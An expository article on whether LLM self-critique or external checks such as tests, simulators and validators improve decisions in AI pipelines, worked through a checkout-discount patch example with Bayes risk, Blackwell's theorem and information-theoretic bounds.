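# Self-critique compared with executable tests and external validators in AI decision pipelines

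## What self-critique and external checks are, and how a decision is scored

An AI decision pipeline is a sequence of model calls, tool calls and checks that ends in one action or answer. Developers have built such pipelines for supply chains, software development and travel planning (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026, *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*). Language models make mistakes, so a pipeline usually checks a draft before acting on it.

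The check can be self-critique, in which a model reviews its own output with no input beyond what it already had, or it can come from an external validator. An external validator is any check whose result comes from something other than the model that produced the output, such as a test suite, a simulator, a database or a proof checker. Self-critique requires one more prompt, while an external check requires tests, data or a working environment, and these don't exist for many tasks. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how useful each form is.

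### A patch to ship or hold

For example, an online shop might deduct a discount twice when a customer presses the back button at checkout and resubmits the order. A developer reports the bug and adds that a code should work only once. A language model reads the report, opens the checkout files and writes a patch (a small set of changes to the code). The patch records each discount code a customer uses and rejects it if that customer tries it again.

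The patch stops the double discount. But the shop's rule allows a code once per order, and a customer who returns a week later with the same valid code now pays full price. That rule is in a file the model never opened. The pipeline must now either ship the patch or hold it for human review.

### Generate, check, revise

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on self-correction, describes a loop with three stages. The model generates a first response. A feedback step comments on it, with or without outside tools. A refinement step writes a new version from the task, the first response and the comments. Some systems skip the written comments and just ask for a better version. In the shop, the model drafts the patch, the feedback step reports any problems, and the model edits the code. The loop runs until the check passes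 or the budget runs out.

The check supplies comments for the revision and determines when revision stops. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) divides self-critique into judging whether an answer is right, writing the critique, and using the critique. A model can approve a wrong patch, notice an error but blame the wrong line, or receive a correct comment and still botch the repair. Models did poorly in all three roles on the study's hard reasoning and planning tasks. Letting the model guess many times and using a sound verifier to pick out a correct guess worked well without any critique.

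The dispute began over how to decide when the loop should stop. In 2023 several groups reported that models improved their answers by criticising them, including in work on Self-Refine, which repeats the loop with a single model. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined where the gains came from. In two of the earlier methods, the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to end the loop, so the model could not spoil an answer that was already right. In Self-Refine, the first prompt left out instructions that the feedback prompt then supplied. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no convincing success for feedback from prompted models on general tasks, but good results where reliable external feedback existed. Both papers concern models much weaker than those of 2026, so their accuracy figures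 are out of date, but the question of what else changed between the first answer and the second applies to any model.

### Sorting the checks

Two questions place a check: what does the checker read, and who set the standard of correctness? The table applies them to the shop.

| Check | What the checker reads | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read in the same conversation | The report, the patch and the model's own reasoning | The model, with the interpretation it already had |
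| Fresh copy of the model | The report and the patch, without the conversation | The same model, starting again |
| Different model | The report and the patch, sometimes more of the code | A model with other training |
| Self-written test | The result of running the patched code | The model that wrote the patch |
| Tests by other people | The result of running the patched code | The shop's developers |
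| Measurement of the outside world | What happens to real orders | What the shop and its customers in fact want |

Rereading is the purest form of self-critique. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a second pass over existing patches for real software issues, with prompts that prohibited tests. Eight patches that had failed now passed, and two that had passed now failed, but this count has no control group. In a matched comparison on 44 tasks, the original patches solved 33, compared with 33 after a structured review and 32 after an ordinary review.

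A fresh copy lacks the earlier reasoning but may still misread the report the same way. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) notes that self-refinement reviews a patch under the same interpretation that produced it. It proposes hiding the report while inferring what problem the patch seems to solve from the patch and the record of how the agent made it, then comparing that guess with the report. In the shop example, the guess might be "each customer may use a code once". The comparison could reveal the mismatch, but it could also miss it, since the report says only that a code should work once.

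Surveys disagree about how to classify feedback from a different model. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) counts other trained models as external feedback, along with tools and knowledge sources. Kamoi and colleagues treat cross-model correction as a separate category and consider it unsuitable for testing whether a model can improve its own answers. Both positions make sense, because the second model reads the same pages as the first but may have learned something different in training, such as that shops usually mean "once per order."

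Self-written tests are the reason for asking two questions rather than one. Such a test runs code, so it looks like an external check, but its expected result comes from the model being tested. In software testing, the procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour is called a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by origin. A specified oracle comes from a formal specification. A derived oracle comes from another artefact, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle detects faults that are wrong under any standard, such as crashes. Where none of these exists, a person has to judge.

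When the task is to fix a bug, an earlier version of the code is an unreliable source for the standard because it contains the bug. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that makes an agent audit its own patch. According to the prompt, wrong patches most often survive review because the reviewer takes the expected answer from what the current code returns, so the agent must work out the right result from the bug report before running the patch. This is good advice, but it would still fail in the shop example. A model that interprets "only once" as once per customer will write a test that expects the returning customer's code to be rejected, and the wrong patch will pass that test.

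Tests written by other people break this link between the error in the patch and the error in the expectation. A measurement can also catch errors in cases that nobody foresaw. The shop could release the patch to a small share of customers and look at which codes it refuses, though some orders would be charged wrongly. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) calls such a verifier "grounded", meaning that its score depends on a signal from the environment that the generated transcript alone does not determine.

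The table does not rank the checks by usefulness. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of check in one setting. A small coding model wrote 16 patches for each of 500 software issues, and each check picked one patch per issue. A pick counted as a success if it passed hidden tests written by humans. Random picks succeeded 39.6% of the time, and perfect picks would have succeeded 65.6% of the time. A judge model that read only the issue and the patch reached 50.2%. Running tests that another model had written after exploring the code reached 49.0%. The best result, 54.2%, came when that same model wrote a checklist and a judge model used it to grade the patches without running anything. The comparison is not clean, because the checklist used two strong models and the tests used one. Still, running code did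 not by itself make a check better than one that only read it.

### The score of a decision

Stating precisely what a check can contribute requires some notation from decision theory. Let Y be whether the patch is right, which the pipeline never observes. Let M be the pipeline's information state when it makes the final decision: the report, the files the model opened, the patch, the conversation, and anything relevant from training. M does not include the file with the once-per-order rule.

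A loss function, ℓ, assigns a loss to each combination of action and truth. Shipping a wrong patch overcharges customers, while holding a right patch causes a delay and takes an hour of a developer's time. Shipping a right patch and holding a wrong one both have zero loss. The shop decides how bad each error is relative to the other, and a hospital would weigh them differently.

A decision rule, δ, turns M into an action. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach with that information:

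V(M; ℓ) = the minimum, over all rules δ, of E[ℓ(δ(M), Y)]

Here E means the average over all the cases the pipeline might face. An ideal reviewer would see exactly M, know how often a report with this wording means "once per order", and always choose the action with the lower expected loss. This reviewer would still ship some bad patches and hold some good ones, and the average loss from those errors is the Bayes risk. The minimum is over every possible rule, including rules that no computer could work out in reasonable time.

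The Bayes envelope is this same quantity treated as a lower bound, since no rule that uses M can get below it. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, use the name for the best expected loss either before any observation or after one particular observation, and average the latter over observations to get the Bayes risk. Ao and colleagues instead use it for the lower bound set by a whole information state, which is the sense that matters for verification.

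A signal is an observation that may depend on the truth, and W denotes a signal that a checker supplies. A test result is a signal if right patches pass more often than wrong ones. A signal is redundant if it adds no information about Y to what M already contains. Running the same deterministic test twice gives a redundant second result. A database lookup is also redundant if it returns a sentence the bug report had quoted, even though the lookup comes from outside. Because the definition allows unlimited calculation, a program's output is redundant when M contains the whole program and its input, although a real model might predict that output wrongly. Ao and colleagues prove that only a non-redundant signal can lower the Bayes risk.

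Real pipelines do worse than the floor. Excess risk is the amount by which a system's expected loss exceeds the Bayes risk of its information state, and Ao and colleagues write the total as the sum of the two. Suppose the patch also has a slip in it and saves the used codes under a misspelt name. The slip is in plain view in M. A model that ships the patch regardless adds to the excess risk, and a second reading may remove that part of the loss. The missing rule belongs to the floor. (Xu and Raginsky measure excess risk from a different baseline, a decision maker who knows the true parameters of the process that generates the data, so their figures are not comparable.)

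### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A false pass is when a check accepts a wrong output. The shop's tests would give one if none of them includes a returning customer. A false rejection is when a check rejects a correct output, for instance because an old test expects the discount to come off again on the second submission. Barr and colleagues use terms from logic for these properties: a sound oracle never gives a false pass, and a complete oracle never gives a false rejection. They note that, in general, no oracle can be both.

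Both errors occur in ordinary test suites. Benchmarks of coding agents commonly use fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, and pass-to-pass tests, which check behaviour that should not change. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of the SWE-Gym task collection, identified three tasks whose pass-to-pass tests require the old behaviour, so a correct fix fails. It also counted 484 false passes, as judged by reviewers from two model families, which had to supply counterexample scripts. Tests added afterwards caught 264 of these false passes.

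One way to test a check is to run it on outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. In a case from *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent built a verifier and tried it on a correct patch, an incorrect patch and an empty one, and all three verdicts were right. But the verifier also restricted file names, and the correct patch used in the test did not trigger that restriction, so the verifier could still have wrongly rejected a different correct patch.

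The loss depends on the two error rates and on how much harm each kind of error does. A check that often rejects good patches may suit a shop where overcharging does serious harm and delay does little. Even a perfect score on the check doesn't guarantee that the task is solved. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* notes this limit on its own convergence theorem. With a complete formal checker, zero errors by the verifier's measure means the task is solved, but with an incomplete test suite, the theorem covers only the verifier's measure.

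### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish the minimum loss that any decision rule could achieve with given information, and this minimum applies to every model. It doesn't provide an estimate of how far a particular model's loss is above the minimum, and that gap may make up most of the loss.

Experiments measure the loss of actual systems on particular models and tasks, but their weak point is the comparison between systems. Ao and colleagues warn that when two systems differ in tools or retrieved text as well as in design, a gain may come from the added information. Kamoi and colleagues ask that the model writing the first draft have every advantage the reviewer has, where practical. If the shop's reviewer can open the file with the discount rule but the patch's author can't, the experiment measures the value of the file. Huang and colleagues add that a loop uses several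 model calls, so the system it is compared with should get the same number.

Audits estimate how often a check passes wrong work or rejects correct work. They compare its verdicts with a better standard, usually human judgement or more tests, but that standard has errors too. Reports from systems in use cover practical difficulties and failures that benchmarks leave out, such as a test suite that takes an hour to run. They seldom include the same pipeline without the check, so they are better evidence of what teams do and what goes wrong than of how much a check improved the decision.

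## Theory: why re-reading the same evidence cannot lower the best achievable error

When a model rereads its information state, M, and writes a critique, it adds text to the pipeline but does not change the Bayes risk, V(M; ℓ). Ao and colleagues prove this in the March 2026 version of their paper, along with the result that a non-redundant signal from outside can lower the risk. The proof is a few lines long and relies on much older results in statistics and information theory.

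### The model

Ao and colleagues describe a pipeline as a network of nodes, such as calls to a language model. Outside information enters the network as signals. Every node can read the common signal, B, while each private signal, Z, reaches only one node. In the shop, B is the bug report. One private signal might be the checkout file that one call opened, and another might be a database's answer to a different call.

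The nodes then send each other messages, such as a draft, a summary, a critique or a vote. Each message depends on what its sender received and on random numbers, because language models choose words partly at random. The last node receives the terminal information state, M, and chooses the action. M often holds less information than B and Z together, since earlier nodes may pass on only summaries. The last node can also receive a verifier signal, W.

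The model assumes that messages never travel in a circle. This still allows a loop of critique and revision, because each round counts as a new node. The model also assumes that the random numbers carry no information about the truth, Y, beyond what the signals contain, which holds for ordinary sampling noise.

### Why another reading leaves the floor in place

Let C be a critique that a model writes from M and some random numbers. The proof compares the best decision based on M alone with the best decision based on M and C.

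1. Take one particular value of M, called m: a specific report, patch and conversation. Let R(a, m) be the expected loss of action a, averaged over all cases that look exactly like m. The best rule picks the action with the smallest R(a, m). The average of these smallest values over all m is V(M; ℓ).
2. Once m is fixed, only the random numbers can change the critique, and they are unrelated to the truth. So P(Y | m, C) = P(Y | m): the chance that the patch is right is the same after every possible critique.
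3. The expected loss of each action after the critique is therefore still R(a, m). Whatever the critique recommends, no action has an expected loss below the smallest R(a, m).
4. Averaging over all m gives an expected loss of at least V(M; ℓ). A rule that ignores the critique can reach this value, so V((M, C); ℓ) = V(M; ℓ).

The argument holds for any prompt, number of rounds or level of model skill. Even the result of a hundred critiques followed by a vote is a function of only m and random numbers. But the argument compares ideal rules, so a real model with excess risk, meaning error above the best achievable, may improve by re-reading.

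Step 2 fails if the reviewer knows something relevant that isn't in M, as a model trained differently might. Its review would then carry a new signal.

### Networks, summaries and lost evidence

Proposition 6 in Ao and colleagues extends the argument to a whole network. For every bounded loss function, the expected loss of the final action is at least V((B, Z); ℓ), the Bayes risk of a single decision maker who sees all the signals. Planners, critics and debaters therefore can't achieve a lower expected loss than one ideal decision maker with the same evidence. The proof orders the nodes so that each receives messages only from earlier nodes. The first message is a function of the signals and random numbers. Substituting it into the next message, and so on through the order, shows that the final action is also a function of the signals and random numbers. The four steps above then apply with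 (B, Z) in place of M.

V(M; ℓ) may be higher than V((B, Z); ℓ), because a summary can drop something important. Suppose one call in the shop's pipeline opened the file with the once-per-order rule but left the rule out of its summary. The pipeline can recover the rule by reopening the file, but not by re-reading the summary. The file is therefore a new signal relative to M, even though the pipeline has already read it, so the theorem does not cover a second look that goes back to the sources.

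Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a version of this result for agents that pass summaries to each other. They show that the lowest error probability achievable from the full context is no higher than the lowest achievable from the summaries alone. This is because someone with the full context can produce the same summaries, apply any method of answering from them, and get exactly the same distribution of answers.

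They also describe an exception. Language models use long contexts imperfectly, so a single model may work as if from a damaged copy of the context. Messages made from the full context can contain more information about the answer than the damaged copy. A well-designed group of agents could then beat the single model, though it still couldn't beat an ideal reader of the full context.

Tran and Kiela tested the comparison on questions that require several linked facts, giving each system the same budget of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model writes while thinking). Averaged over four models and two question sets, a single agent with 500 tokens answered 39.0% correctly, compared with 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for a chain of agents. With 100 tokens, the single agent did worst, at 29.0%, compared with 37.0% for the debate and 36.4% for the chain. Tran and Kiela say that 100 tokens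 is too few for a useful chain of reasoning. The models date from 2025, and the differences at 500 tokens are small. The experiment suggests that splitting up the work brought little benefit at 500 tokens, but it doesn't measure the best achievable error.

A later version of the paper by Ao and colleagues has an example in which the error floor is easy to calculate. Two service providers must be free in the same time slot, and a coordinator has reports that narrow the shared slot down to h equally likely candidates. The coordinator can check up to q times whether a provider is free in a given slot, and must then choose. The chance of choosing correctly is at most (q + 1)/h, or 1 if that is smaller, because after a run of negative answers the coordinator has ruled out at most q slots and can guess one more. With ten candidates and no checks, the limit is 10%, however long the coordinator reasons.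 Four checks raise it to 50%, and nine make success certain.

### What an outside signal adds

Corollary 9 covers a verifier signal W that arrives at the end. Ao and colleagues prove that V((M, W); ℓ) ≤ V(M; ℓ) for every bounded loss function, because a rule that receives W can always ignore it. The same four steps used for the critique show that the two sides are equal for every loss function if W is redundant given M. Otherwise, the inequality is strict for at least one bounded loss function.

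The words "at least one" matter because a non-redundant signal may lower the Bayes risk for one team and do nothing for another that weighs errors differently. In the patch example, the best rule ships a patch when the chance that it is right is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. A non-redundant test divides patches that looked equally good into a group more likely to be right and a group less likely to be right. If the threshold lies between the two groups, the test changes a decision and lowers the expected loss. Otherwise, the pipeline makes the same decisions as it would without the test. We can always choose losses that put the threshold between the groups, which proves the strict part for this two-action case.

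Ao and colleagues conclude that self-critique which only re-reads M can't move the Bayes envelope, but executable tests and external validators can. They don't always do so, because a test's result is redundant when M already contains everything needed to work it out. A test from the shop's developers isn't redundant, because its expected result depends on a rule that the model never saw.

### The patch in numbers

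Suppose that, given everything in M, the patch has a 0.6 chance of being right. Under 0–1 loss, shipping a wrong patch or holding a right one counts as a loss of 1, and a correct decision counts as a loss of 0. Shipping has an expected loss of 0.4 and holding has one of 0.6, so the best decision is to ship, and the Bayes risk is 0.4.

Now add a test that 95% of right patches pass and 20% of wrong patches pass. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

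| | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patch is right | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Patch is wrong | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 |

After a pass, the chance that the patch is right rises to 0.57/0.65, or about 0.88. After a failure, it falls to 0.03/0.35, or about 0.09. The best rule is to ship after a pass and hold after a failure. This rule is wrong when a wrong patch passes or a right patch fails, so its risk is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11.

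The test lowers the risk by 0.40 − 0.11 = 0.29 of the loss from one wrong decision, and the shop should spend no more than that on running it. If a wrong decision wastes ten hours of work, the test is worth running when it takes less than 2.9 hours.

Suppose instead that the critique is independent of the truth given M, approving 70% of right patches and 70% of wrong ones. The chance that the patch is right stays at 0.6 whether the critique approves or rejects it, so the best rule is to ship either way, and the risk stays at 0.40. A pipeline that followed the critique would ship 70% of the wrong patches and hold 30% of the right ones, raising the expected loss to 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46.

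A signal can also be informative without improving the decision. Suppose a patch has a prior chance of 0.9 of being right, and a lenient test passes 95% of right patches and 80% of wrong ones. After a failure, the chance that the patch is right drops from 0.90 to 0.69. Shipping is still the better choice, so the expected loss stays at 0.10. Holding every patch that fails would raise it to 0.125, because the failures include more right patches than wrong ones.

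The same lenient test becomes useful if the losses from the two errors change. Suppose shipping a wrong patch is five times as bad as holding a right one. Without the test, the shop would still ship every patch, at an expected loss of 0.50. With the test, it would hold the patches that fail, which would lower the expected loss to 0.445, so the test would be worth 0.055.

### When a check is worth its price

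How much a test is worth to a shop depends on how uncertain the shop was beforehand. Under 0–1 loss, the stronger test, which passes 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones, is worth most when the patch is equally likely to be right or wrong, where it lowers the risk by 0.375. When the prior probability that the patch is right is 0.9, the test lowers the risk by only 0.035. The test is worth nothing above a prior of about 0.94, because the shop would ship even after a failure, or below about 0.17, because the shop would hold even after a pass. A better coding model can therefore make an unchanged test less valuable per patch.

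A second test is worth less than the first. Suppose it has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If a patch fails the first test, the second can't change the decision. If the patch passes, the second test lowers the risk by about 0.055. Averaged over all patches, the reduction is about 0.036, compared with 0.29 for the first test. So the shop should run the second test only on patches that pass the first, and only if it costs less than 0.055.

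Ao and colleagues treat human review separately because it adds another possible action rather than another signal. Their rule sends a case to a person when the best automatic action has a higher expected loss than review. Suppose a quick review by a senior developer has an expected loss of 0.10. After the stronger test passes, shipping has an expected loss of about 0.12, so review is better. After the test fails, holding the patch has an expected loss of about 0.09, so the pipeline should hold it. Review is better only after a pass because the test's false passes leave more doubt than its false rejections do. By this rule, disagreement between agents or a long discussion isn't enough reason to call in a person.

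### The older theorems

Corollary 9 applies a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 and generalised in 1953. Blackwell compared experiments, meaning sources of observations whose probabilities depend on the truth, such as a test with known pass rates. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could reproduce it by adding noise to the other's results, without looking at the truth again. A critique written from M is a garbling of M.

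By the theorem, one experiment allows an expected loss at least as low as another's in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. If the second is a garbling, the imitation argument above applies, because anyone who has the first can add the noise themselves. The converse is harder to prove. If the second is not a garbling of the first, it allows a lower expected loss in some decision problem. Ao and colleagues use the converse for the strict part of Corollary 9.

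Most pairs of experiments have no such ranking, and which one is better depends on the losses assigned to each kind of error. For example, the stronger test passes 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones, while a stricter test passes 70% of right patches and 2% of wrong ones. The prior is again 0.6. If both errors are equally bad, the expected loss is 0.11 with the first test and 0.19 with the stricter one. If shipping a wrong patch is ten times as bad as holding a right one, a shop without a test would hold everything, for an expected loss of 0.60. The first test can't improve on that because too many of the patches it passes are wrong, but the stricter test lowers the loss to 0.26.

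Blackwell's condition covers all decisions, so it can be stricter than a particular pipeline needs. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, studies when a compressed record is good enough for one fixed task. Compression merges histories that used to be distinguishable, which causes a loss only if some merged histories have no best action in common. A summary that drops the customer's name loses information, but this is harmless if the shop would make the same decision for every customer. Leaving out the once-per-order rule matters because the right decision depends on it.

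The data processing inequality is a related result about information. Mutual information, I(Y; M), measures how much seeing M reduces uncertainty about the truth, Y, on average. If a critique C comes from M and unrelated noise, then I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; M), so the critique can't contain more information about the truth than M does. *On Experiments* (2025) derives this inequality from a more general theorem about experiments by using log loss as the loss function.

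### The value of a check in bits

Under log loss, the pipeline reports a probability q(y) for each possible truth y instead of choosing an action. Its loss is −log q(Y), where Y is the actual truth. The loss is small if the pipeline gave the truth a probability of 0.9 and large if it gave 0.01. The value of a signal has an exact formula under this loss.

Let p be the true probabilities given the available information. The expected loss from reporting q is

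Σ p(y) log(1/q(y)) = Σ p(y) log(1/p(y)) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the report. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best report is therefore p itself, and its expected loss is the entropy. Averaging over all information states gives

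V(M; log) = H(Y | M)

V((M, W); log) = H(Y | M, W)

where H(Y | M) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after seeing M. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(M; log) − V((M, W); log) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | M, W) = I(Y; W | M)

This difference is, by definition, the conditional mutual information between W and Y given M, which is the information W provides about Y beyond what M provides. It is zero exactly when W is redundant given M. So under log loss, every non-redundant signal has positive value, however weak.

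Log loss has no upper limit, so it falls outside Corollary 9, which concerns bounded losses. The Brier score, the squared error of the stated probabilities, is bounded. Ao and colleagues derive a formula that, when applied to a verifier signal, gives the signal's value under this score as the average squared distance between the probabilities before and after the signal. As with log loss, this value is positive whenever the signal is non-redundant, so the Brier score provides the loss function that the strict part of the corollary requires.

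The table applies the three loss functions to the checks from the patch example. Logarithms are base 2, so information is in bits.

| Check | Prior chance of a right patch | Value under 0–1 loss | Value under log loss | Value under Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger test (95% and 20% pass) | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Critique unrelated to the truth | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient test (95% and 80% pass) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.006 |

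A more informative test doesn't always lead to better decisions. At a prior of 0.6, the strict test provides about 0.40 bits, less than the stronger test's 0.47. But when shipping a wrong patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the strict test reduces expected loss by 0.34, while the stronger test doesn't reduce it at all.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) ask whether log loss deserves special treatment in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They measure the benefit of a signal as the drop in the best achievable loss, a definition they trace to Morris DeGroot's 1962 work. They then require that merging possible truths the signal can't tell apart does not increase the measured benefit. For example, suppose a patch can be right, wrong about returning customers, or wrong about expired codes, and a test responds the same way to both faults.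 Counting the two faults as one should not make the test look more informative.

Only mutual information, up to a choice of units, meets this requirement when there are three or more possible truths, but many measures meet it when there are two, including the drop in 0–1 loss. The basic shop example has only "right" and "wrong", so the requirement gives no reason to prefer 0.47 bits to 0.29 errors avoided. The number of errors avoided is more useful to a shop that must ship or hold.

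### A limit on the two error rates

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a bound that, unlike the Bayes risk, requires neither a prior probability nor a loss function. They study agents that repeatedly rewrite both a program and its tests. At each round, a gate accepts or rejects the candidate version. A candidate is good if it performs at least as well as the current version in real use, and bad otherwise.

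Let P₊ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when the candidate is good, and P₋ the distribution when it is bad. Let α be the gate's false-rejection rate and β its false-pass rate. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the evidence has the same distribution for good and bad candidates and 1 when the evidence separates them perfectly.

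To prove the bound, let S be the set of evidence on which the gate accepts. The false-rejection rate is 1 − P₊(S), and the false-pass rate is P₋(S). Their sum is 1 − [P₊(S) − P₋(S)]. The bracketed difference can't exceed TV, so the sum is at least 1 − TV. A randomized gate is a mixture of deterministic gates, so the same bound holds.

If a gate uses only the stronger test's result, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.25. Following the test reaches that minimum, with error rates of 0.05 and 0.20. The unrelated critique has a TV of 0, and its error rates add up to 1. Making the gate stricter only trades false passes for false rejections.

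The bound applies to everything the agent can see, including the results of tests it runs itself. Those results may still separate good candidates from bad ones, and Guo and colleagues state that the bound does not imply that such evidence is always uninformative. They add that an outside signal helps only if it makes candidates easier to tell apart in a way that matters for real use. The size of TV in practice has to be measured experimentally.

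Huang uses the same distance, TV, to calculate how much an external check is worth. If good and bad cases are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error probability from the free evidence is (1 − TV)/2. If a wrong conclusion loses r in each of T periods, a check that settles the question is worth (Tr/2)(1 − TV). For example, if a wrong conclusion would lose eight hours of work in total and TV is 0.75, the check is worth at most one hour. Huang presents this as an application of the classical theory of the value of information. The simple formula depends on the equal prior odds.

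### A separate result about calibration

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) claims that self-evaluation without labels provides no information about calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence has a calibration gap of 20 points at that level. The supporting theorem concerns estimates of the average gap over many questions. It compares two possible worlds in which the model's inputs and outputs, including its confidences, are identical but the true answers differ. An estimator without access to the true answers must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

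This is a worst-case result, and the largest error it allows comes from an extreme pair of worlds. In one of them, accuracy exceeds confidence by 100 points, which requires a model that reports zero confidence and is always right. The theorem also does not cover the decision to ship or hold one patch. A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Wang found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy in three models on a large multiple-choice exam. A pipeline could use that confidence to choose which patches to test, but it would need known outcomes to learn how often patches with a reported confidence of 90% are correct.

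## Theory: why a real model can still gain from re-reading

Re-reading can't lower the Bayes risk, but it can lower a real model's excess risk by catching mistakes in the use of M. A later version of the paper by Ao and colleagues sets out what can reduce each part of the loss:

actual risk = V(M) + e(M)

Here e(M) is the excess risk. (Ao and colleagues write the information state as H rather than M.) More calculation can lower e(M), at best to zero, but only new evidence can lower V(M).

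### A second pass over the same figures

Ao and colleagues explain the split using a service centre's capacity as an example. In a similar case with invented numbers, a centre has ten staff hours free tomorrow, and a model must accept or reject a plan with jobs of 4, 3 and 5 hours. The model miscalculates the total as 10 hours and accepts the plan, which actually needs 12 and doesn't fit. M contains everything needed to see this, and a second pass that adds the hours again will probably find the mistake.

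Suppose that, of 100 such plans, 60 fit according to the records and 40 don't. Six of the 60 will fail anyway because an employee is off sick and the records don't mention it. An ideal reader accepts the 60 and rejects the 40, making six errors, so V(M) is 0.06. If the model's first pass makes the same six errors and also accepts ten of the 40 because it adds numbers incorrectly, it makes 16 errors, so the actual risk is 0.16 and e(M) is 0.10.

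A second pass catches eight of those ten plans but wrongly rejects two workable ones. That leaves 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 errors, and e(M) falls to 0.04. The second pass helps only because it corrects more errors than it introduces. Further passes might remove the last four avoidable errors, but correcting the other six requires phoning the centre to ask who is at work.

Sometimes there is no excess error for re-reading to remove. Ao and colleagues had a model propose eight service assignments from short reports. One reviewer saw only the proposal and the same reports, while another could also request the full source records. The proposals were right in five cases, and the reviewer with only the reports was also right in five. The reviewer with source access got all eight right after reading 2.25 more records on average.

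Accuracy alone would not explain why the report-only reviewer failed to help, so Ao and colleagues listed every state of the world consistent with each report and worked out the best possible decision. Every decision by the planner and the reviewer already had the lowest achievable error probability, which averaged 0.454. The reviewer therefore had no reasoning mistakes to correct in these eight cases, though the sample is small.

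Other tasks leave plenty of excess. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) averages results from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues over 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote over five runs was right 74.7%. The vote added no evidence, so the whole gain must have come from e(M). When the five agents then debated, they reached 71.5%, better than a single run but worse than a vote on their answers before the debate.

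*PACE* also proves a version of the no-gain theorem for agents that all have the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the theorem applies to ideal readers and that a limited model can improve by spending more computation on the same text. The theorem therefore can't show whether debate or voting makes better use of a given number of tokens.

### Information that a limited reader can use

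The split shows how much room for improvement there is, but not how text made from M can help a reader who already has M. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a reader can do with it.

Their definition starts with a predictive family, F, which is the set of rules available to the reader. Each rule f takes an observation, or nothing, and gives a probability to every possible truth. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any rule in the family can reach:

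H_F(Y | X) = the minimum, over rules f in F, of E[−log f[X](Y)]

Usable information is the drop in this quantity when the reader receives the observation X:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

If F contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information, and no calculation can increase it. With a smaller family, calculation can.

For example, suppose a patch works only if two settings in different files agree. Each setting is independently on or off with equal probability, and the reader's rules can use either setting but can't combine them. Either setting alone leaves the chance of agreement at one half, so the usable information is zero bits, although the mutual information is one bit. Now suppose an earlier step compares the settings and writes "they differ" in its notes. A rule that reads this line gets the full bit. The notes contain nothing that wasn't in the files,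 so V(M) is unchanged, but the lowest log loss this reader can reach drops from one bit to zero.

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps without working it out again. This is why a critique that lists the hours of each job and their total can help.

Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover a message from its encrypted form, so both forms have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. Real readers, however, can get almost nothing from the encrypted form. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously: processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. This wording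 is better for self-critique because it doesn't suggest that a critique can replace missing evidence.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the reader's computing time instead of naming a set of rules. They consider all programs that can model some data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure a reader with this much time can extract, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, what still looks random to that reader.

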